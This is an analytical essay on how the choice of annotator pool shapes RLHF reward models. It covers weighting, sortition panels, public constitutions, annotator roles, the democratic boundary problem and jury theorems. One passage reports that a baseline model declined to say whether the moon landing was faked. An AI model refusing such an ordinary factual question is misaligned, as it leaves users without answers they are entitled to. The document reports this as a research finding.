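Correcting for the missing labels is easier in the simulation than in real life, because Eckman and colleagues removed the stricter annotators' labels at random, so the remaining labels were like the missing ones.

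### People the platform never reaches

Groups G and H in the running example differ in taste, which a developer can't look up in advance, so in practice developers weight by recorded traits such as age. Suppose half the target population is over 50, but only a fifth of the annotator pool is. Few people over 50 do crowdwork. Those who do are comfortable with computers, and 70% of them prefer a short answer to a long one, compared with only 30% of other people over 50. Among younger people the figure is 60%, whether or not they do crowdwork.

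| | Share preferring the short answer |
|---|---|
| Pool without weights | 62% |
| Pool weighted by age | 65% |
| Target population | About 45% |

The weights are calculated correctly, but they make the result less accurate. A reward model trained on this pool would score the short answer higher, although most of the population prefers the long one.

Weighting works if, within each group, whether someone joins the pool is unrelated to the opinions that the labels measure. Developers have little way of checking this from the labels alone. Hu and Collier found that annotators' recorded characteristics explain little of the variation in their labels, so most of the variation is between people in the same demographic group, and demographic weights don't adjust for it. This doesn't prove that crowdworkers' opinions are unusual for their age or education, but if they are, a pool can match the census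 and still produce unrepresentative labels.

A developer could weight annotators by attitude instead, but would then need to know how common each attitude is in the target population. Official statistics include population counts by age and sex, but not by whether people like a chatbot to hedge. Broad categories are also a problem, because giving more weight to PRISM's African participants would mostly increase the influence of South Africans.

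### A citizens' assembly drawn from PRISM

Organisers of citizens' assemblies have a similar difficulty, because only some of the people they invite agree to come. They use sortition, which means drawing members by lottery from the volunteers, under quotas that make the assembly resemble the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied sortition to the raters in PRISM in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*.

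The quotas used US figures for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and each group's share could differ from its target by up to a tenth of that target. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 of the 1,394 available raters, so matching seven traits at once meant leaving out about nine in ten. The quotas covered each trait separately and set no targets for combinations, such as Black women.

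Many different panels satisfy such quotas. Sana and colleagues used an algorithm called LEXIMIN to set the probability of drawing each panel. LEXIMIN maximizes the lowest chance any rater has of being picked, then the next lowest, and so on.

They trained one model on a single panel drawn this way and another on everybody, with each rater weighted by their chance of selection. Write $L_i$ for the average DPO loss over the comparisons that rater $i$ supplied, $S$ for the panel, $k$ for its size and $\pi_i$ for the rater's chance of being in it. The two objectives are

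$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{panel}}(S) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i L_i$$

In both, $L_i$ is an average, so a rater with a hundred comparisons counts no more than one with ten. In the second, someone with a 30% chance of being picked by the lottery counts three times as much as someone with a 10% chance.

The objectives are closely linked. Over many draws, rater $i$ sits on the panel in a fraction $\pi_i$ of cases, and therefore

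$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{panel}}(S)\big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(i \in S)\, L_i = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}}$$

The weighted objective is the average of the panel objective over all the panels that the lottery might have drawn.

To compare the results, Sana and colleagues took 75 principles for AI behaviour that an earlier project had collected from American adults. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle. Five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered all 3,000 questions, and GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers to each question five times, with the order shuffled. The last column of the table shows how many of the other four versions each version outranked, on average.

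| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

The panel model won 61.8% of comparisons against the model trained on the full unweighted pool, and the weighted model won 52.0%. Sana and colleagues conclude that training on demographically representative raters brings a model closer to the values of a representative public.

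### Was it the panel's make-up?

The panel and the weighting both target the same population on average, so if representativeness produced the panel's large advantage, weighting everyone should have produced much of it too. But the weighted model barely beat the unweighted one. Some other difference between the panel and the weighting probably explains the panel's advantage.

The smaller the dataset, the better its model did, and repetition is one possible explanation. Every model got 3,538 training updates, enough for two passes through the full dataset, about 12 through PRISM's US sample, and about 20 through the panel's much smaller dataset. Sana and colleagues noticed that training on the small datasets had changed the models more, so they retrained on those datasets with fewer updates until the amount of change matched. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but the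 retrained panel model was still trained on each comparison about 12 times.

Luck is another possible explanation. The published ranges around the win rates are narrow (60.2% to 63.4% for the panel), but they come from resampling the rankings, so they leave out the variation from drawing a different panel. If a population is evenly split on something, two random groups of 145 will differ by nearly 5 percentage points on average. Sana and colleagues found the same order with two smaller Llama models, but this is weak evidence against a lucky draw because those models learned from the same panel. They suggest that the panel beat PRISM's US sample because the lottery protects people with rare combinations of traits. That protection applies across all the panels the lottery could draw, and any one panel can still leave such people out. None of the five models was trained on 145 raters picked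 purely at random, which would have been the obvious comparison.

The weighted model's small gain is better evidence about representativeness, since that model used all the data and the same number of passes as the unweighted one. But its weights both shifted the balance between groups and gave every rater equal influence before that demographic adjustment, while in the unweighted model, raters with more comparisons had more influence. Training on all raters with equal influence and no demographic weights would show which change mattered.

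The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of the 145 members took part in PRISM as US participants, and 27 were in the British group. For example, a retired Protestant in Leeds could fill a place meant for one in Ohio. Sana and colleagues accepted such substitutions to have enough people to draw from. As a result, the model judged closest to American principles learned mostly from people outside the US, and it did better than a model trained on 230 participants from the US sample.

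GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and graded the answers, so what counted as following a principle depended on how GPT-5.2 interpreted it. Its five rankings of the same answers were very similar, but this consistency is little evidence of whether Americans would agree with them. It also preferred the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time, a mild tendency but still larger than the weighted model's entire lead.

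Many of the principles describe qualities that people in most countries would want, such as clear and concise answers. A more capable chatbot can follow those principles better, whoever trained it. Testing a model trained on a second panel, matched to Indian census figures for example, against the same American principles would show whether the first panel had captured anything distinctively American.

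### Asking the public for principles

The 75 principles came from a project that asked people for rules instead of comparison labels. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered them from 1,002 American adults. PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. Race was not a criterion because the company's tools didn't track it.

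The researchers also screened out anyone who knew nothing about generative AI, because earlier trials without the screen had produced poor data. They expected this to cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But about two in five had not, and they may well want different things from a technology they have never read or talked about. Weighting by age or income would still have left them out.

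Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They voted 38,252 times and contributed 1,127 statements, which fell to 275 once the researchers had removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training on principles couldn't meet. To pick the winners, software sorted voters into two groups with similar voting patterns and multiplied the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other:

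$$\text{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 1}, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 2}, s)$$

A statement needed a group-aware consensus (GAC) score of about 0.72 to be included. The two groups had 708 and 386 members. A statement with 98% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller would have 88% support overall, but it would score 0.69 and fail. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74 and pass.

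*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority that votes as a bloc and so forms most of one group, but not a minority spread evenly across both groups. If a tenth of each group rejected a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would still score 0.81.

The researchers chose the cut-off only so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own, 95, to make training comparable. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on being accessible to people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

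Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

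The model trained on the public's principles also matched Americans' survey answers slightly worse, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the principles called for impartiality, so the model more often refused to take a side. People may want a chatbot to say something different about politics from what they would say themselves. An audit based on opinion polls would therefore have given this model a lower score for following the public's request.

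The models also still depended on annotators, because both learned helpfulness from the same human feedback data. The public's principles governed the part of training meant to prevent harm. Participants did not say how to resolve conflicts between principles, which left that to the model.

### Public comment on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to judge specific cases. Participants had to be able to read English, but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts. OpenAI selected the prompts and used a model to write three of the four responses so that they reflected different opinions.

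A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same responses by following the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI cautions that this model had learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore be between the participants and earlier annotators. Participants and the model disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

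Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It rejected participants' request for more political content tailored to particular people, citing the risk of mass targeting, and deferred their request for erotica for consenting adults. The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published that October fits this account. It allows a persuasive speech for a candidate, forbids messages aimed at one person or demographic group, and still restricts erotica.

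OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling the participants on targeting. The participants had judged one conversation at a time, while the danger comes from millions of conversations. But overruling them meant that the participants made suggestions and OpenAI's staff decided which to accept. OpenAI did not ask the participants afterward whether the final wording was what they had meant.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) reused the survey to find out why people ranked the responses as they did. Participants had written and rated criteria for a good response to each prompt. The researchers condensed these to about four per prompt, then tested the criteria on new responses with 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. In both groups, people preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. It is mildly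 encouraging that criteria from one sample worked about as well for a different one.

Hitzig and colleagues still warn that other populations would produce different criteria and scores, and that eligibility rules and volunteers' choice to take part shaped this sample. In one prompt, a parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The condensed criteria require the response to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Even with the same recruitment standards and arithmetic, a sample drawn mostly from countries where the majority rejects that view might have kept the opposite criterion.

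### One pool, two populations

All of these methods require someone to choose a population first. Huang and colleagues chose American adults partly because several of the researchers lived in the United States, and they argue that any such project should state which public it represents so that nobody mistakes it for everyone. OpenAI writes about both benefiting all of humanity and reflecting the people it serves, which are different populations. Liu and colleagues think the central statistical challenge is deciding what to estimate, rather than fitting a richer model.

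The choice of target population can decide which answer the reward model ranks first, even when the statistics are perfect. Suppose that in the earlier pool of 800 members of G and 200 of H, each group's annotators are typical of it, and that G makes up half of all adults but 70% of the product's users. If the developer chooses adults as the target, the weights are 0.625 for G and 2.5 for H, and the reward model ranks answer B first. If the developer chooses users, the same labels get weights of 0.875 and 1.5. G's weighted share is then 70%, above the tipping point of two thirds, so the model ranks A first.

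## Is the learned target relative to the sampling frame?

In the example with adults and users, more labels would have measured more precisely what the developer's chosen group prefers, but they would not have settled which ranking was right.

### Stating the claim exactly

The estimand of a reward model, which is the result that training approaches as labels accumulate without limit, depends on who the annotators are, which prompts they see and which answers they compare. For a single prompt $x$, let $A$ be the distribution of annotators, with each person weighted by the number of labels they give, and let $D_x$ be the distribution of candidate answers. Under the idealised assumptions of the Borda theorem, training ranks each answer $y$ by

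$$B_A(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim A}\big[b_i(x,y)\big], \qquad b_i(x,y) = \Pr_{z \sim D_x}\big[y \succ_i z\big]$$

Here $b_i$ is the share of candidate answers that person $i$ likes less than $y$. A real reward model shares its weights across prompts, so the mix of prompts also affects its scores.

The order of two answers is population-independent if every pool under consideration produces the same order. Leaving ties aside, this holds for all pools formed from a group of people exactly when everyone in the group gives the higher $b_i$ to the same answer. Their agreement is sufficient because $B_A$ is an average over people. It is also necessary, because if one person disagreed, a pool of that person alone would reverse the order.

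In the running example, groups G and H both rank B above C, so B outranks C whatever the mix of the two groups. They disagree about A and B, so the order of A and B depends on the mix.

Since one dissenter is enough to fail the test, hardly any pair of answers would pass it for the whole of humanity. A more useful question is how different a pool would have to be to reverse the order of the two answers. Suppose 95% of one pool and 85% of another prefer the answer that correctly names South Africa's president. The gaps between the two answers' scores are then 2.94 for the first pool and 1.73 for the second. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the tilt strength is 3, it gives the correct answer 99.99% of the time after training on the first pool and 99.5% after training on the second. The choice of pool changes the scores but makes almost no difference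 to what the language model says.

At the other extreme, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the conversation about the "lynching tree" unsafe. In a pool of only those two groups, the majority verdict would change from safe to unsafe once Black raters made up roughly 41% of it.

If an annotator pool gets South Africa's president wrong, a developer can look up the answer and has a good reason to exclude that pool. A contested moral question may have no comparable answer to look up, depending on whether moral facts exist. If the developer counts annotators as competent only when they agree with the researchers, competent pools will agree by definition, so their agreement is not evidence that the learned target is independent of the pool.

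### Relative to the frame, or to the population?

The library survey's result of 70% is correct for card-holders, but it would be a mistake to use it for all adults. A sampling frame that leaves people out causes an error only if someone wanted to learn about those people.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let $c$ be the share of the target population that the frame covers, and let $\theta_F$, $\theta_N$ and $\theta_P$ be the support for an answer inside the frame, outside it and in the whole population. Since $\theta_P = c\,\theta_F + (1-c)\,\theta_N$,

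$$\theta_F - \theta_P = (1-c)(\theta_F - \theta_N)$$

For the library, the error is 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.24, the gap between 70% and 46%. The error is large only if the frame misses many people and those people think differently from the people it includes. The formula also works for Borda scores, because they are averages over people, but not for Bradley–Terry scores.

Good coverage can make assumptions about people outside the sampling frame unnecessary. If a frame covers 60% of the population and 90% of the people in the frame prefer an answer, at least 54% of the population prefers it, whatever everyone else thinks. Crowdwork platforms cover far too few people for a guarantee like this. For example, any conclusion about African preferences from PRISM's frame assumes that South African crowdworkers have preferences similar to those of people in Nigeria and Egypt.

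*The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data* (2024) distinguishes undercoverage, where the frame misses members of the target population, from overcoverage, where it includes outsiders. Annotator pools can have both problems. The citizens' panel drawn from PRISM to match the United States had overcoverage, since it included many people from other countries. A chatbot is also an outsider when a crowdworker lets it do the labelling.

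The InstructGPT paper did not claim to represent the public's preferences, so its reward model can't be wrong about them, however unusual the labellers were. If another company trained a reward model on the same labels and advertised it as representing humanity's preferences, the company would be wrong, even if the two models gave identical scores.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) also proves that if the target is the population's average score for each answer, even unlimited comparisons from a perfect sampling frame may not be enough to determine it.

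### One label in three roles

Coverage matters for some purposes and hardly at all for others. Coyne's three roles for annotators help explain why, because the same label means something different under each role.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to tell whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. One answer lists warning signs, while the other declines and suggests showing the mushroom to a local expert. An annotator who is asked which answer is more harmful picks the list.

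If annotators extend the designers' judgement, the label is correct when the designers would also have picked the list. The designers may overrule an annotator who disagrees with them, since the annotator's task was to reproduce their view. A pool is biased if it departs from the designers' views in a consistent direction, so experienced mushroom pickers could be biased even if they know more than the designers. Coyne accepts that a good pool for this role would probably resemble the designers demographically, and thinks the usual complaints about diversity are misplaced here.

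If annotators give evidence about a fact, a label preferring the refusal is correct when people who get the list come to more harm than people who get the refusal, some of whom will eat the mushroom anyway. A pool of annotators is biased if its mistakes lean one way. For example, people who have never picked a mushroom might overrate the danger. Doctors from a poison centre would be better annotators than a sample matched to the census. Coyne adds that members of a group sometimes notice harms that outsiders miss, so a wide range of annotators matters more than correct proportions. Immigrants, for example, may know that a deadly local species looks like an edible one from home.

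Annotators can also give evidence about a community's views. The label is then correct if most of the community considers the list more harmful. In a country where families pick mushrooms at weekends, most people might find the refusal silly. A pool of annotators is biased if its views differ from the community's, unless its members are good at judging what other people think.

If annotators have authority, the label is a vote on how the chatbot should behave. It can't be mistaken if it rests on a reasonable reading of "harmful". The annotator pool is then biased if it leaves out people it is supposed to represent or gives them too little say, even if correcting this would not have changed the result.

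| Role | Whose view or what fact the target depends on | Is agreement among annotators a sign of quality? | Is a majority vote suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | The designers | Yes | Usually |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | Yes | Usually |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community | No | No, it hides how divided people are |
| Authority | The people represented | No | Only with a further moral argument |

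Only the last two roles make the target relative to a population, as it was in the library survey. In every role, though, the labels depend on who is in the pool, and the loss function is the same. The training record does not show which role the developer had in mind.

According to Coyne, annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers agree to be bound by them. OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec does not meet the second condition because the company kept the final decision. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion.

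### Do developers mix the roles?

Coyne argues that developers often combine the roles in ways that defeat their own purposes. A developer who wants to learn community standards, for example, shouldn't reject annotators for disagreeing with the designers. He also argues that vague instructions leave annotators unsure which role they have, and that companies may describe a process as public input while making the decisions themselves.

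Coyne's evidence for the first charge is mixed. He classifies InstructGPT as extension, partly because its researchers screened applicants for agreement. He then criticises them for also asking applicants which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which suggests that annotators were supplying evidence. But he allows an exception when the designers themselves want to follow a fact or a community's standards. Researchers who want their model to avoid offending a group have good reason to hire people who can recognise what offends it, so the two criteria are compatible.

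He classifies Anthropic's early work as evidence and says that a chat channel for discussing hard cases diluted the annotators' judgements with the researchers', though he concedes that the channel may have been necessary. If it had made the annotators judge just as the researchers did, the two groups should have agreed on much more than 63% of comparisons, but that figure comes from a doubtful sample.

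Coyne's classification is also not always clear-cut. He counts DeepMind's Sparrow as evidence because its raters looked for violations of rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". But he also says that designers who write specific principles for constitutional AI are extending their own judgement, and by that standard Sparrow's designers did the same when they wrote its rules. He counts jury learning as authority, but the person using the system picks the jury, so it meets his condition of random or representative selection only if that person chooses such a jury.

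The objection about vague instructions is stronger. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying by whose standards. Suppose a third of annotators judge the mushroom answers by what they think company policy is, and 90% of them pick the list as more harmful. Another third judge by the actual danger and split evenly. The rest judge by local custom, and 20% of them pick the list. Overall, 53% pick the list, but that figure doesn't estimate the policy, the danger or the custom, and recruiting a more representative pool wouldn't change that.

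Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. That is plausible, but unclear requests and differences in taste also cause disagreement, and he has no experiment that separates these causes. One could randomly assign each annotator a question about company policy, actual danger or community opinion, then check whether agreement rises within each group and whether verdicts differ between groups.

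Coyne's concern about decisions presented as public input applies less to InstructGPT than to companies that advertise public participation. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that such participation can be democratic in name only. It also points out that RLHF is compatible with letting either experts or the affected public decide, so the training method doesn't settle who should.

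Coyne proposes having different groups label different kinds of questions. Experts would check a medication dose, a sample of the community would judge whether a swear word is offensive, and designers would choose the chatbot's tone. He would give the public authority over how a chatbot handles political controversy. This seems sensible, but the developer still has to decide how much each set of labels counts when they conflict, and Coyne acknowledges that this raises the question of roles again.

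### Who counts, and who decides?

When the target is relative to a population, somebody has to choose the population. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) separates three decisions for designers who want an AI system to follow society's views: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

Baum's example of standing is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. They gain from a quick journey, while everybody else shares the pollution. Collecting more data from passengers would not correct this, because the people outside the car have no standing. Children are another difficult case, since surveys of adults leave out everyone under 15, who made up about a quarter of the world's population when Baum wrote.

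Even when it is settled whose views count, the way those views are measured can change the answer. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses compared with present ones. The estimated rates ran from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worthless, and much of the variation seemed to come from the methods. Wording may also have affected ratings in a very small test by Ghafouri and colleagues, in which 15 people rated two pairs of differently worded requests with the same meaning. The average harm ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points out of 100, though the difference was statistically significant for only one pair.

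To illustrate aggregation, Baum describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon became abusive. The people who wrote to Tay most had the most influence on it, much as prolific annotators do in standard reward-model training.

Baum argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because the decisions determine how the AI would work out an answer. He concludes that following society's views has a weaker justification than its supporters think, and that designers might do as well to choose an ethical view directly. This goes a little too far, because a developer who chooses the population and then accepts its judgments on thousands of prompts still imposes less of their own views than one who decides every prompt alone. Baum concedes that asking society can reduce how much designers impose.

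Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task of alignment is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than the one true moral theory. Halpern and colleagues describe alignment similarly. John Rawls's veil of ignorance tests fairness by asking people to choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. Somebody who might turn out to be a pedestrian would hesitate to let passengers alone decide how cars drive. But the test needs a list of the people you might turn out to be, so someone still has to decide who has standing.

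### A vote cannot settle who may vote

Political theorists call this the boundary problem. If a group should decide by voting, it seems that people should also vote on who belongs to the group. But that vote would need its own list of voters, which would require another vote, and so on without end.

In the running example, suppose now that G makes up 45% of adults and 70% of users. Then B wins if the target population is adults, and A wins if it is users. Members of G therefore want the target population to be users, and members of H want it to be adults. If the choice is put to a vote, whichever population votes will choose itself, because G has a 70% majority among users and H has a 55% majority among adults.

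Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, reply that a decision can be democratic even if some of the decisions behind it were not. If a monarch sets fair voting rules just before handing over power, the people's later votes can be democratic even though they never voted on those rules. By the same reasoning, a developer can choose a population without holding a vote first. The choice still needs a justification, and Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson look for one in whatever makes democracy desirable, which theorists will describe differently.

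### The people affected

A natural justification is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions a version for annotation, in which developers pick the people whom potential harms would affect most directly. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin restates an argument from 2007 and defends a much broader version, which would include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda.

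Suppose a developer is deciding whether a chatbot should help tenants write complaints to their landlords. Helping affects landlords, and refusing affects tenants. If only those affected by the actual outcome had a say, nobody could tell who should take part until the decision was over, so both groups must take part. But the developer could also have spent the same effort on something else, which would have affected other people. By this reasoning, Goodin concludes that, ideally, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

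Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, objects that if the principle includes everyone, it no longer draws boundaries, which is what it was wanted for. It also doesn't show which smaller group is the best substitute when including everyone is impossible. It therefore doesn't help a developer who can't recruit the whole world choose between the product's users, one country's adults and an online sample from 19 countries.

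Goodin is not worried about including too many people. He argues that if people vote purely on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and won't affect the result. Lagerspetz imagines 1,000 affected people voting alongside a million unaffected people, and doubts that the million would vote at random, since people also vote out of prejudice or a wish to control their neighbours.

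Unaffected people could change the result even if they voted at random. If 90% of 1,000 affected people prefer one option, they give it a lead of 800 votes. The margin among a million random voters has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so the affected people's choice would lose about one time in five. A reward model trained on everyone's labels would also learn a reward gap of about 0.002 between the two options, compared with 2.20 from the affected people's labels alone. People with no interest in an issue can skip an election, but annotators usually get paid to judge every pair.

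Giving more weight to those with more at stake would help, but somebody must measure the stakes. Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that defining the people by their relation to a decision makes the original puzzle worse, because someone has to judge who qualifies and each decision may need a different group. Using different groups is easier for a developer training a reward model than for a state, since the developer can ask different people about medical and political prompts and has no laws to enforce, but the developer still decides which prompts go to whom.

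Some affected people, such as future generations, can never be annotators. If the target population includes them, every sampling frame omits them, and weighting can't correct the omission. Goodin considers having guardians represent their interests. Lagerspetz replies that this isn't participation, because the people represented cannot authorise their representatives. In Coyne's terms, a guardian could give evidence about future people's interests but would have a weak claim to their authority.

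### The product's users

Users are a more manageable target population. The developer usually has a list of accounts, so the sampling frame can nearly match the population, although only some users will answer. *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022) describes a rival principle under which the people subject to rules should have a say in them. This principle also supports choosing users, because a chatbot's refusals and habits apply directly to them. The analogy with law is imperfect, since people can switch to another chatbot but can't opt out of the law.

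The main difficulty is that a chatbot can also affect people who never use it, such as a landlord who receives a complaint written with it, a voter who reads a campaign message written with it, or a person someone else asks it about. Letting users decide gives these people no say, much like the pedestrians in Baum's car example.

The developer also helps determine who its users are. Suppose 70 of every 100 users belong to G, so the reward model ranks A first. If half of the 30 members of H dislike the result and leave, G's share rises to 82%. The next round of labels then shows more support for A, although nobody has changed their mind.

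## Could any pool reveal a value that does not depend on who is asked?

When members of H stop using the chatbot and the labels shift towards A, a larger share of the current users prefers A. This doesn't show that A has become a better answer, unless "better" only means "preferred by the current users". A population-independent value would be a standard for judging answers that stayed the same whomever a developer asked. If such a standard exists, a reward model could learn its annotators' preferences perfectly and still rank answers wrongly by that standard.

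### The argument from variation

There is a quick argument that no value is independent of who is asked. Different pools give different labels, and a reward model learns people's preferences only from those labels, so each pool has its own standard and there is nothing further to estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces the underlying idea to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who inferred from people's disagreements that "there is nothing by nature good or bad".

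Disagreement about a value doesn't show that the value depends on who is asked. If two thermometers in the same room read 19 and 23 degrees, at least one is faulty and perhaps both are, but the room still has a temperature. *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (Enoch, 2008) makes the same point about slavery. The ancient Greeks thought slavery was permissible and we do not, which shows only that no view of it has had everybody's agreement. To conclude that there is no truth about slavery, one must also assume that neither side was mistaken, and nobody who believes in moral truth has a reason to accept that. David Velleman, who is sympathetic to relativism, grants in LibreTexts' edition of *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that clashing moral norms don't prove that no universal morality exists.

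The thermometer comparison only exposes a gap in the argument. We have other reasons to believe in temperature, and we can test a thermometer in melting ice. For many pairs of chatbot answers, nobody has a comparable way to test an annotator's judgment.

A more careful version of the argument treats disagreement as evidence, rather than proof, that no value is independent of who is asked. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that differences in people's ways of life explain their moral disagreements better than the idea that many of them have badly misperceived an objective fact. If labels differ with annotators' upbringing, upbringing may be enough to explain the disagreement.

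Enoch defends a strong form of moral realism, on which some moral truths are objective and can't be reduced to facts about nature or opinion. He replies that some moral disputes are really about nonmoral facts. For example, two cultures may treat their dead differently because they believe different things about what happens after death. He doubts that this explains every dispute, since teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain would hardly have made him a supporter of human rights. He attributes the rest to ordinary causes of error, above all self-interest. Peter Singer, for instance, argues that we ought to give almost all our money to famine relief. If Singer is right, self-interest explains why few people agree, since those who did would have to either give up their savings or think less of themselves.

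If Enoch's explanation is right, annotators should disagree most where they have something at stake. Developers could check, for example, whether landlords and tenants differ more over a letter of complaint about a landlord than over a recipe. But confirming this would not establish realism because, as Enoch accepts, an opponent can agree that interests shape moral beliefs and add that interests shape moral truths too.

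He also claims only that some moral truths are objective. Whether a chatbot should help someone poison a neighbour could have an answer that doesn't depend on who is asked, while whether it should use exclamation marks might not. A reward model puts both on one scale, and its scores don't distinguish them. Annotators who have to pick a winner will pick one in both cases.

A realist could also fall back on the view that moral truths exist but our opinions don't reflect them. Enoch calls this a very small comfort. It wouldn't help a developer, because no pool's labels would then be evidence of those truths. A pool can reveal a value only if the value exists and the labels reflect it.

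### What a large number of judges can do

Suppose that answers do have a population-independent value and that annotators have some grasp of it. Annotator $i$'s rating of an answer can then be written as

$$y_i = v + b + e_i$$

where $v$ is the true value, $b$ is an error that all the annotators share, and $e_i$ is that person's own error. If the individual errors are independent and average zero, they cancel as the pool grows, and the average rating approaches $v + b$. The shared error stays. A hundred thermometers from a factory that prints every scale two degrees too high will together give a very precise reading that is two degrees too high.

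The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the equivalent result for votes in 1785. Let an odd number $n$ of judges choose between two options, one of which is correct. If each judge is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ judges are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ that makes a majority.

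| Judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | 74% | Almost 0% |

With 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that percentage further.

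In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the existence of an objectively correct option as the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. These theorems show how likely a majority is to find the correct answer, given how reliable the individuals are, but they assume there is one and so can't show that it exists. A 60 to 40 split in the labels could come from judges who are mostly right, from judges who are mostly wrong, or from people with different tastes on a question that has no correct answer.

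On factual matters, a developer can estimate $p$ by mixing in questions with known answers. Contested moral questions have no agreed answers to mix in, so nobody can check whether $p$ is above 50%. Agreement among annotators doesn't settle this, because they can agree by sharing a mistake.

Even when the theorem's conditions hold, standard training doesn't use everything the annotators know. Suppose 101 independent annotators, each right 60% of the time, split 61 to 40 over which of two answers is factually correct. If both answers were equally likely to be correct before the vote, the odds that the majority is right are $(0.6/0.4)^{61-40}$, or about 5,000 to one. A reward model that fits the individual labels scores the majority's choice only 0.42 higher than the other answer, which corresponds to a 60% chance of being preferred. This supports Coyne's view that a majority vote usually suits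 questions of fact.

### What a shared culture does to independence

Condorcet's judges must neither influence one another nor share any source of error. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that, in the classical model, the latest common cause of all the votes is the truth itself. In a courtroom, the votes have a later common cause, which is the testimony all the jurors hear. If a witness lies convincingly, a thousand jurors can be as wrong as twelve. Annotators can share a schooling, a religion or a contractor's training session, and they usually share the developer's instructions, so a mistake in those instructions can affect every label.

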